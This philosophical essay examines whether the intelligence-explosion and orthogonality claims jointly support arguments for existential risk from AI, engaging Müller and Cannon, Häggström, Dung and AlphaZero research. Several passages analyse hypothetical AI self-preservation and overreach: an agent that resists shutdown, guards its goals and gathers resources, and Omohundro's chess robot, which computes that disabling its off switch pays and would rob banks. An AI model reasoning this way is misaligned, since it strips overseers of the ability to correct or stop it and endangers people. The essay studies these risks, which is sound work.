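# Can the intelligence explosion and the orthogonality thesis both be true? How the answer depends on what intelligence means

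## The two claims and the risk argument that joins them

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines repeatedly design better machines until they far exceed human intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, including goals that people would find pointless or monstrous. Many of those who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction rely on both ideas. Müller and Cannon (2021), two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, doubt that this works. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they argue that an explosion beyond human control requires a broad kind of intelligence, while orthogonality is true only of a narrow kind.

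### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good did not spell out the steps in between, but they are easy to fill in. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design something better than itself. Its successor can then repeat the step from a higher starting point. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the process would stall if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

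Good's definition covers all intellectual activities. He expected his machine to handle ordinary language, translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed, and on a natural reading moral reasoning is an intellectual activity too. But his argument for the explosion uses only one intellectual activity, designing machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but was hopeless at poetry would not meet Good's definition, though it might still set off an intelligence explosion.

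Good did not assume that people would lose control, either. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He later put its value to the world above that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant.

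Later writers mostly use the word superintelligence. In a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Müller and Cannon quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect far beyond human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". He defined it by performance, leaving open how the machine works inside and whether it has conscious experience. Bostrom's definition is broad, like Good's, but has "virtually all" where Good's has "all".

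### Intelligence and goals as separate axes

Bostrom also named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an instrumental goal is a means to another goal. For someone saving money to visit a sister abroad, the savings are an instrumental goal, and the sister's company may be a final one. Bostrom's thesis concerns only final goals. Everyone agrees that a clever agent picks its instrumental goals differently from a stupid one.

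Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Much of his case depends on this definition, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal, just as a route planner works equally well for every destination. He also warns against judging possible minds by human ones. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains and are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, even though they seem very different to us. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

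The main philosophical objection starts from beliefs that motivate by themselves. If seeing that an act is wrong necessarily moves an agent to avoid it, and greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, then some goals are closed to a superintelligence. The philosopher John Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection, in a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. One reply is David Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act, since action also takes a desire. Bostrom accepts Hume's support but has three replies that do without it:

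- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- A machine might be so alien in its construction that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and still pursue whatever goal its builders gave it.

Danaher expects a firm believer in objective moral truths to reject the reply about overriding desires and argue that moral beliefs would override the desires instead. He finds the reply about missing beliefs harder to defeat.

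Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, which would make him intelligent in the sense the thesis requires. This argument works, but only for that sense of intelligence. If intelligence includes sensitivity to good reasons, the thesis becomes a different claim, and Bostrom's arguments do not apply to it.

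"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complex goals, or the processing power to use them in its decisions. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon also read the qualification as making room for such paradoxes, not for ethical limits. These small exceptions do not rule out a superintelligence with a trivial goal, because the first applies only to unintelligent agents and the second concerns whether an agent stays intelligent over time.

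The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from this modest claim to one about which goals are likely.

### The paperclip maximiser

The stock example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Theorists describe such a goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Here the number is simply the count of paperclips. The agent compares its options by expected utility:

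EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For each action a, the machine multiplies the utility U of every possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. Suppose it can keep its one factory running, which is certain to yield a million paperclips, or gamble on a new process with a 60 per cent chance of three million and a 40 per cent chance of none. The safe option scores 1 million and the gamble 1.8 million, so it gambles. The sum doesn't depend on whether paperclips are worth having. If the utility function had a minus sign in front of it, the same machine would work just as skilfully to get rid of paperclips.

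The usual reason to doubt that a machine with such a dull goal would leave people alone is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Bostrom lists five of these shared goals, and credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering papers on the subject in 2008. The paperclip maximiser has reason to survive, because it can make more paperclips if it still exists. It has reason to keep its final goal, because a later self that preferred thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. It also has reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more raw material, because each would raise its output. An agent whose final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would have nearly the same instrumental goals. In Bostrom's account, human beings might threaten such an agent, and they are made of matter it could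 use.

Modest goals do not obviously reduce the risk. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as it gives up nothing it values by doing so. But the convergence thesis has limits. An agent with reliable advisers may gain little from becoming more intelligent, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken the resources. Bostrom claims only that the shared goals would help in a wide range of situations, and does not claim to predict an agent's particular actions.

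A machine's motive to become more intelligent connects orthogonality to Good's intelligence explosion. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit with new equipment. Instrumental convergence provides a fuller answer. Nearly any final goal gives an agent some reason to improve itself, and Bostrom thinks this reason is very strong for an agent that has open-ended goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. If he is right, an explosion doesn't depend on anyone giving a machine a special desire for progress, because a goal such as making paperclips would supply the motive.

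### The argument in two premises

Müller and Cannon reconstruct what they call the standard argument for existential risk, by which they mean chiefly the risk of human extinction:

- Singularity claim: there is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and it would be out of human control.
- Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

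"Singularity" is a common name for the moment when superintelligent AI arrives. The risk argument depends on both premises. If people kept control, they could correct or switch off a machine with a terrible goal. Losing control would be no disaster if high intelligence guaranteed good conduct, unless the best course of action were to end humanity. Müller and Cannon consider that possibility and set it aside.

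The reconstruction simplifies its sources. It drops Bostrom's "more or less" from the orthogonality premise, which matters little because the exceptions are so small. It also leaves out instrumental convergence, which matters more. Without it, the argument shows only that a superintelligence might happen to have a goal hostile to people, not that a great many harmless-looking goals would be dangerous too.

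The phrase "would be out of human control" drew an objection almost at once on the forum LessWrong, where Cannon had started a discussion of the paper under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. A commenter named Steve replied that few people who worry about AI believe anything so strong. He said that nearly all of them think superintelligent AI *could* be out of control, and that a more pessimistic group, including him, think the probability is unacceptably high. The reply from the paper's side was that "would" did mean "definitely", and that the argument may need a different form.

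Earlier writers differed on this point. Alan Turing, to whom Häggström traces the singularity claim, wrote in 1951 that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". Good's proviso about docility left the matter open. Müller and Cannon support the premise by saying that it is hard to control beings more intelligent than humans. But hard does not mean impossible, so their reason supports "could", or perhaps "probably would", better than it supports "would".

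How much the difference between "would" and "could" matters depends on the argument's conclusion. Häggström points out that a risk is just a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. Here, that probability is the product of three others: the chance that people build a superintelligence, the chance that it escapes control if they do, and the chance that an escaped superintelligence has a goal fatal to humanity. "Would" sets the second chance to one. If we make up values of 50 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the third, the risk is then 5 per cent. If the chance of escape is only 20 per cent, the risk falls to 1 per cent. That is still a risk, so "could" is enough for the conclusion as stated, provided that it means a real chance and that the other two chances are also above zero. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the machine's intelligence is no reason to set the third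 chance to zero, but the thesis doesn't determine what that chance is.

The two versions also differ on whether containment is worth attempting. If a superintelligence would certainly escape, the outcome depends entirely on its goals, and work on containing it is wasted. If it could escape but might not, containment might still lower the risk. "Could" is the easier premise to defend, and an agent that doesn't satisfy it doesn't satisfy "would" either. But it requires only a nonzero probability of escape, which is a very weak claim. Häggström is wary of the word "nonzero" because readers take it to mean "tiny". His own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years, which he defends in a book, is close to the 10 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord suggests.

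### Compatibility, validity and danger

Three questions here are easy to confuse. The first is whether the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are consistent with each other, and the answer may depend on what "intelligence" means in each.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Two true claims can fail to combine into a valid argument if a word they share changes meaning between them. Müller and Cannon allege that the risk argument has this fault, though they accept both premises under what they consider the right reading of each. If the two claims instead contradicted each other, the argument would be valid in standard logic, because there would be no case in which the premises were true and the conclusion false. But it would be unsound, since a sound argument also needs true premises.

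Neither of the other questions settles whether AI is dangerous. A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Müller and Cannon grant that a highly capable machine with only means-end intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, which takes their side, says, "We do not say that there is no XRisk". Both claims could also be true and the future could still go well, because the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to have almost any goal, including a good one.

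## Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the risk argument equivocates, meaning that it uses the word "intelligence" in two different senses. On their reading, the singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals an agent has.

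### The evidence for two notions

For the singularity claim, Müller and Cannon's main evidence is Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The definition compares superintelligence with human beings, so they take it to be human intelligence with "more" of it. They admit that this is vague, and it is also a loose reading of a definition that concerns only performance. But a weaker point is enough for their argument. People think about what is worth doing, and an intellect that outperforms them at nearly everything should be able to do that too.

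The evidence about the orthogonality thesis is more direct, since Bostrom states that "intelligence" in the thesis means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Müller and Cannon place him in a long tradition. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than 70 definitions of intelligence into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the standard approach to AI as building optimising machines and feeding objectives into them. In this approach, the objective comes from outside and stays the same however good the machine becomes at reaching it. But Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who points out that nothing in formal decision theory stops an agent from updating its utility function while keeping its probabilities fixed. He finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected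 this possibility.

In the slides for a later talk, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, Müller (2022) describes general intelligence as defining problems as well as solving them. A chess player with general intelligence can ask whether to try to win this game, and whether winning is important at all. In a later handbook chapter, *Philosophy of AI*, Müller mentions two sorts of reflection: on which goals are relevant to one's action now, such as food or shelter, and on which goals one should pursue. The first sort is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a machine with a fixed utility function that valued both food and shelter would also have to choose between them, and would choose whichever added more utility. Only the second sort of reflection could remove a final goal.

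One passage from Bostrom weakens the textual case. He adds to his definition of intelligence that this instrumental sense is the most relevant one for understanding the causal impact of a machine superintelligence. Müller quotes the passage on his slides. Escaping human control is surely a causal impact, so Bostrom seems to have intended the instrumental sense for both premises. If so, he did not equivocate. He may still have been wrong to think that instrumental intelligence is enough for escape, but that is a substantive question that quotations can't settle.

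Readers might switch between the two senses even if Bostrom does not. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine pre-registered studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In two of the pilot studies, people rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read about the gain in intelligence then rated the AI as more moral, though also as more dangerous. People evidently take "intelligent" to imply something about goodness. But this finding is only about what people infer, and a machine could still be intelligent and wicked.

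"Goal" may be ambiguous too. In the same slides, Müller separates real goals from "as-if" goals. An agent aims for a real goal, is aware of it, and finds subjective value in it. A self-driving car that turns right at a traffic light has only an as-if goal, a target that somebody set from outside. If the orthogonality thesis is about targets and general intelligence involves real goals, the two premises use "goal" in different senses as well. I doubt that this helps much against the risk argument, because a machine steering towards a target can do as much harm as one that cares about it.

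### The rewritten argument

Müller and Cannon mark the two senses with subscripts, g for general and i for instrumental:

- Singularity claim: superintelligent_g AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence_i can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent_g,i AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises in this form. What they reject is the step to the conclusion, since the orthogonality thesis no longer tells us anything about the goals of the AI that escapes control. A small table sums up the tension:

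| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

The question marks are theirs. To rescue the argument, one would need a row that reads "consistent" twice.

The entry "inconsistent" covers two different worries here. For general intelligence, the worry is that an agent able to reflect on its goals would give some of them up. For instrumental intelligence, the worry is that an agent with only that kind of intelligence would never get out of control. Such an agent would lack the ability, but this doesn't make the combination contradictory. The entry also doesn't mean that the agent is harmless.

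Using two notions of intelligence makes the argument invalid, so its defenders have to pick one. Müller and Cannon argue that either choice undermines one of its premises.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis says that any level of general intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe. They argue that a person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it, and that a far greater intellect should be able to do the same. They consider four objections: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

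Häggström agrees with them about two of these. An AI that could not reflect on goals would not be a superintelligence, and in AI theory a goal just is what the system acts towards, so it makes no sense to say that an AI has revised its goal but doesn't act on it. He thinks the other two are possible, and "sometimes" is a weak reply to them. It shows that intelligent agents *can* revise their goals, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since the thesis requires only that some possible intelligent agent does not. Müller and Cannon conclude fairly cautiously here that orthogonality "will need very substantial new arguments to become credible", which puts the burden of proof on its defenders but does not refute it.

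The argument could instead use the word to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon grant, with some reservations, that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, but they doubt that it would escape human control. A program that plays the board game Go superbly is no threat as long as it considers only the board. To become one, it would have to widen its frame, the set of considerations it treats as relevant to its problem. Müller and Cannon suspect that an agent able to do this could also come to see that its goals need examining. If so, its intelligence would no longer be merely instrumental but general, and the difficulty about goals would return.

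They consider two repairs, one that appeals to moral relativism and one that imagines an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation, and judge that each would need a defence nobody has given. They also concede that notions of intelligence may form a continuum, from the strictly instrumental, through notions that allow some widening of frames, to unlimited reflection on goals. I think this concession damages the dilemma more than either repair does, because their two-row table leaves out the notions in between. They mention that technical work on AI goals may find a "middle way", but they do not pursue it.

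Müller and Cannon report that they could not reconstruct the argument so that it is valid and its premises are true. They do not think any notion of intelligence is both general enough to assure existential risk and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection on goals. If none is, they say, there is no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They present this conclusion as tentative. Its heading includes the words "as yet", and they add that they could be wrong, that they may have missed another argument, and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

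Müller and Cannon do not claim that AI poses no existential risk. But their conditional claim that there is no sound argument goes too far, because it could apply only to arguments that rely on orthogonality in this form. Müller restated the position more carefully the following year. He wrote that the two claims "might both be true", "but only with those indices", and that he and Cannon saw no interpretation of superintelligence that allowed for both existential risk and orthogonality.

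### A broken inference or a false premise

Müller and Cannon make two objections. The first is that the inference uses "intelligence" in two senses, which doesn't show that either premise is false. The second is that general superintelligence rules out some final goals. If it does, the orthogonality thesis is false of general intelligence, and rewording the argument can't fix it.

Defenders of the argument could fix the equivocation by adding the missing premise, that any level of *general* intelligence can be combined with any goals. The charge therefore matters only if that premise is false or nobody can support it.

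Müller came close to saying this himself. In the online discussion of the paper he offered a more formal version of the argument, which in outline is:

- If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is existential risk for humanity from AI.
- There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
- Therefore, there is existential risk for humanity from AI.

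This argument is valid because it has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and the same AI has to meet both conditions, so the meaning of "superintelligent" can't change partway through. Müller's objection is now that the second premise is doubtful, because an AI with broad enough abilities to escape might be unable to have certain goals. I think this states his case better than the journal version does, because the disagreement is really about that premise.

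The formal version also assumes more than the conclusion requires. An AI could be an existential risk if it can have even one goal that would be fatal to humanity, whether or not it can have every other goal. The word "can" is also ambiguous. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from possible goals to likely ones. That move would be a separate equivocation, over the strength of the thesis, and someone who used "intelligence" consistently could still make it.

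A natural way to resist the whole charge is to treat instrumental intelligence as a part of general intelligence. People can plan and find means to ends, after all, besides whatever else they can do. If the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, it might seem to carry over to anything that includes it. Müller and Cannon anticipate this, and reply that the thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. They are right, as writing out the two theses shows:

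- Orthogonality_i: for every level of skill and every goal, there is a possible agent with that skill and that goal.
- Orthogonality_g: for every level of skill and every goal, there is a possible agent with that skill and that goal *which can also reflect on its goals*.

Orthogonality_g implies orthogonality_i, but orthogonality_i does not imply orthogonality_g. By analogy, vehicles of any speed can be any colour, and a fire engine is a vehicle, but it doesn't follow that fire engines can be any colour. Whatever makes a vehicle a fire engine might also restrict its colour.

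But this shows only that it *might*. Müller and Cannon still have to give a reason to think that reflection restricts goals. If general intelligence is instrumental intelligence plus something more, they also have to say which part lets an AI escape human control. If planning, persuading people and designing better machines are enough, the singularity claim holds in the instrumental sense. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relied only on skill at designing machines. The dilemma works only if escape requires reflection about goals, or some ability that no agent can have without such reflection.

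### A model with eight agents

A toy model makes the logic easier to see. Suppose every possible agent has either high or low skill at finding means to its ends, either can or cannot reflect on its final goal, and wants either paperclips or something benign. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of agent. Now suppose that any agent able to reflect on a goal of making paperclips gives it up. Two kinds drop out, which leaves six:

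| Skill | Able to reflect? | Paperclip goal | Benign goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Possible | Possible |
| Low | No | Possible | Possible |
| High | Yes | Impossible | Possible |
| Low | Yes | Impossible | Possible |

In this little world, any level of skill can still be combined with any goal. An agent that cannot reflect can want paperclips whether it is highly skilled or unskilled. Orthogonality_i is therefore true, but Orthogonality_g is false because no reflective agent wants paperclips.

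We also assume, with Müller and Cannon, that escape takes general intelligence, which here means high skill together with reflection. If people will build such an agent and lose control of it, both subscripted premises are true. But the agent that escapes has a benign goal, so if benign goals are safe, there is no existential risk. The premises are then true and the conclusion is false, so Müller and Cannon are right that the argument as they rewrote it is invalid.

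If we then put back a highly skilled paperclip maximiser that can reflect on its goal and keeps it, both premises are as true as before, but the machine that escapes might now want paperclips. We cannot tell from the premises which of the two worlds we live in. So once both sides agree that only reflective agents escape, the dispute is only over whether this agent is possible. Someone who does not agree that only reflective agents escape would look at the top row instead, and ask whether the highly skilled maximiser that cannot reflect might get out by itself.

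The model is too favorable to Müller and Cannon because it includes only two goals. An agent that gave up paperclips might adopt another goal that is equally bad. Häggström, following a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a superintelligence's final goal moving through the space of all possible goals and asks where it could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers one true morality and obeys it, it could settle in only one place. There might also be an intermediate number of places, or the goal might never settle.

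Müller and Cannon need to show much more than that reflection rules out paperclips. Suppose reflection ruled out every goal except three, one of them fatal to humanity. The orthogonality thesis would then be badly wrong about reflective agents, but the existential risk would remain, and which goal the machine ended up with might depend on how its designers first set it up.

### Whether the missing agent is possible

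Häggström's direct reply is that all intelligence is instrumental. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he sees no need for a second notion until someone produces a clear counterexample. The claim is more plausible than it may sound, because even skill at moral reasoning could help a paperclip maximiser, which would have to predict how people will react and persuade them. If Häggström is right, both premises use the same notion and the charge of equivocation fails.

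But usefulness isn't quite enough, because an ability can serve a goal and also change it. A woman who learns Italian to get a better job might start reading Italian novels and, as a result, stop caring about the job.

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for narrow means-end skill. If Häggström's "instrumental" intelligence covers every cognitive ability, including reflection on final goals, the thesis becomes the broad one they doubt, and it needs a new defence. He has renamed the abilities without filling the model's empty cell. To fill it, he would have to show that an agent could have all the abilities needed for escape, use them fully, and still keep a goal such as making paperclips.

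He does argue for this, on the ground that switching goals would usually make an agent less likely to achieve its present goal. But he admits to "a bit of circularity", since he assumes that such stable final goals are possible, and on some views about morality they would not be.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Müller and Cannon wrote that the orthogonality thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, and leaves open whether intelligence goes together with reflection or with skill at moral reasoning. He is clearly right about this, because Bostrom's formulation doesn't mention reflection. A superintelligence might be perfectly able to reconsider its goal and have no motive to change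 it, which exactly describes the missing agent. But describing an agent doesn't show that it is possible. Dung supports the description with the same point about agents protecting their goals, which *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes.

Dung also thinks critics of orthogonality must show that an agent needs specific final goals before it can have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. That seems too narrow to me. Critics would succeed equally well by showing that certain abilities inevitably change the goals of any agent that acquires them. Müller and Cannon's remarks about reflection suggest this kind of argument, but they support it with the human case, which is a weak basis for a claim about every possible agent.

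A tendency for more intelligent agents to have better goals would not be enough for Müller and Cannon either, because it would not make the orthogonality thesis false. In a short summary of his article, Dung recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Perhaps intelligence did help the others see what was wrong with Nazism. But Dung notes that there were exceptions, and a thesis about possibility needs only one. A strong tendency would still be good news, since it would lower the chance that an escaped superintelligence had a terrible goal.

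Some of the difficulty may come from expecting the abilities involved in general intelligence to come together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and rejects the idea that it is a unified capacity. On this definition, "general" means broad and has no special connection with reflecting on goals. The paper also predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. If so, a machine could be far better than people at engineering and strategy but worse than most people at asking whether its goals make sense.

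Müller and Cannon could answer that such a lopsided machine does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring. As Dung points out, an AI might overpower humanity if it were better than people in a few strategically important domains, whether or not it counted as superintelligent.

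## A game-playing program that steps outside its game

In its narrowest sense, intelligence is skill at one task. Müller and Cannon's examples of instrumental intelligence are programs that play board games, and the best of these have been stronger than any human player for about a decade.

### Winning, losing and nothing else

AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalls that AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and trained a separate copy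 for each game, starting from random moves. The chess copy then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none.

AlphaZero's goal is to maximize a score, z, which the rules set at the end of each practice game at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A neural network takes a position and outputs a forecast of z and a probability for each possible move. A search through likely continuations uses both to choose a move. Training then adjusts the network so that its forecasts come closer to the real scores and its move probabilities come closer to those the search produced. If someone replaced z with −z throughout, the same procedure should produce a program that plays to lose.

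Silver and colleagues did not train a program to lose, but later work comes close. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes retraining AlphaZero from scratch on altered versions of chess, including one in which stalemate counts as a win instead of a draw. The settings were the same for every version, and the program learned to aim for whatever the new rules rewarded. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019), Schmidt, Moran and colleagues separated skill from goal inside the program. Their network forecasts what will happen in the game, and a separate rule turns the forecast into a value. In one of their examples, the network gives a 60 per cent chance of a win, 35 per cent of a loss and 5 per cent of a draw. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the position is worth 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. With the signs reversed, the same forecast makes it worth −0.25. The program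 would need some retraining after such a reversal, because its forecasts describe games between players trying to win. But that is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that such a combination of skill and goal is possible.

In a single training run of 700,000 steps, AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play. Its goal stayed the same throughout, with a win worth +1.

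The range of goals is tiny, though. AlphaZero can aim to win, lose or draw, but not to make paperclips, because nothing in it represents a paperclip. The orthogonality thesis survives this because it is about possible agents, and an agent that uses a Go program as a tool could have almost any goal. A charity might use the program to play exhibition matches and raise money, and a swindler might use it to cheat at tournaments.

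### Why AlphaZero stays on the board

AlphaZero's self-play improves it only at Go. The network plays against itself and learns from the games, and the improved network plays the next ones, which is a little like Good's intelligence explosion. But people fixed the network's design, the search method and the learning procedure before training began, and no move on a Go board changes any of them. AlphaZero surpasses everyone at Go, but playing Go doesn't include designing machines, so Good's argument doesn't apply to it.

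The Go program also has no way to escape human control. Its network's input is a stack of 19 × 19 grids that show where the stones are, where they were over the last few moves and whose turn it is. Its output covers 362 options, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. Stopping the operator from switching it off is not one of those options, so the program can't even consider it. More computing power would let the program search further ahead through the same 362 options.

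Even AlphaGo's most original play stayed within these limits. In the second game against Lee, its Move 37 was so strange that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. The move surprised people because it fell outside their idea of good Go, though it was still within the rules. Hassabis calls it a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, but adds that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go.

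### Omohundro's chess robot

Arguments about existential risk describe a different kind of game player. Omohundro (2008) opened his paper on the basic drives of AI systems by arguing that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) considers a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has reason to prevent that, and if the roboticist keeps trying, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It could use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks. It would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, because then it would play less chess.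 It would also improve its own search algorithms and eventually redesign itself completely, and that redesign could start an intelligence explosion.

The robot doesn't need to fear death to do any of this, as some invented figures show. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it for good tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 wins. If disabling the switch is sure to work but takes up the time it would need to win 100 games, it can expect 9,900 wins, so it disables the switch. The calculation includes harm to the owner only if someone has added it. Schmidt and colleagues describe a harmless version of the same indifference in AlphaZero, which often makes slack moves once victory is certain because a narrow win scores the same as a crushing one.

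Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, shortens the argument further. If a system's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess when it is off, it should try to stay on. He says his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, but his nephew already knows what an off switch is. The inference is simple, but the hard part is the knowledge it starts from, which AlphaZero doesn't have.

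*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raises this objection against Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that people defined for it, so it makes no sense to suppose that more computing power would lead the program to pursue that goal outside the space. It adds that widening the space by hand begs the question. In its example, people who teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

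This is right about AlphaZero, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument about his robot. He gives the robot a goal about games played in the real world and asks what would follow. The post concedes that a chess player with a wider range of actions could be expected to find the tactics he describes. So the two sides agree that a program confined to the board is safe however well it plays, and that a chess player that can act in the world may be dangerous. Omohundro's story doesn't explain how a machine confined to the board would come to act in the world.

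### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon call this missing step "widening the frame". The term comes from the frame problem in AI, which was originally how to tell a logical reasoning system what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Moving a cup, for example, changes the cup's location but not the colour of the walls. Müller and Cannon mean the most general version of the problem, which is how to specify what is relevant in a given situation. AlphaZero never faces this problem because its programmers solved it in advance by restricting the program to the board. Omohundro's robot has to work out that the power supply is relevant to its chess and the wallpaper isn't.

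The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that intelligence includes the ability to "jump out of the task" at hand and look over one's own work. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing because something more important has come up.

Their other example compares a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. He has to think about many things, including how to survive, but his problem stays roughly the same. The general's problem keeps changing as the battle changes. She has to decide which parts of it matter now, and she may give up one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that calling both of them problem solvers misses the difference between finding the best solution within one frame and moving between many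 frames.

That difference is real, but they need a different one. Their general gives up a battle because it no longer serves her settled aim of winning the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. The adult who lets the child win already cared more about the child's enjoyment than about the result. Both drop an instrumental goal for the sake of another goal that stays in place, and a machine with a fixed utility function could do the same. A general can decide that her war is unjust and resign, but many brilliant generals have not done so.

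Müller and Cannon argue from these cases roughly as follows. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine must notice that things outside the game are relevant, and a machine that can do this has a broad ability to recognise what is relevant. Whether its goal is worth pursuing is also relevant, so the machine should be able to recognise that too. They ask why its realisations would stop just short of that point, and write that the line "seems to be arbitrary".

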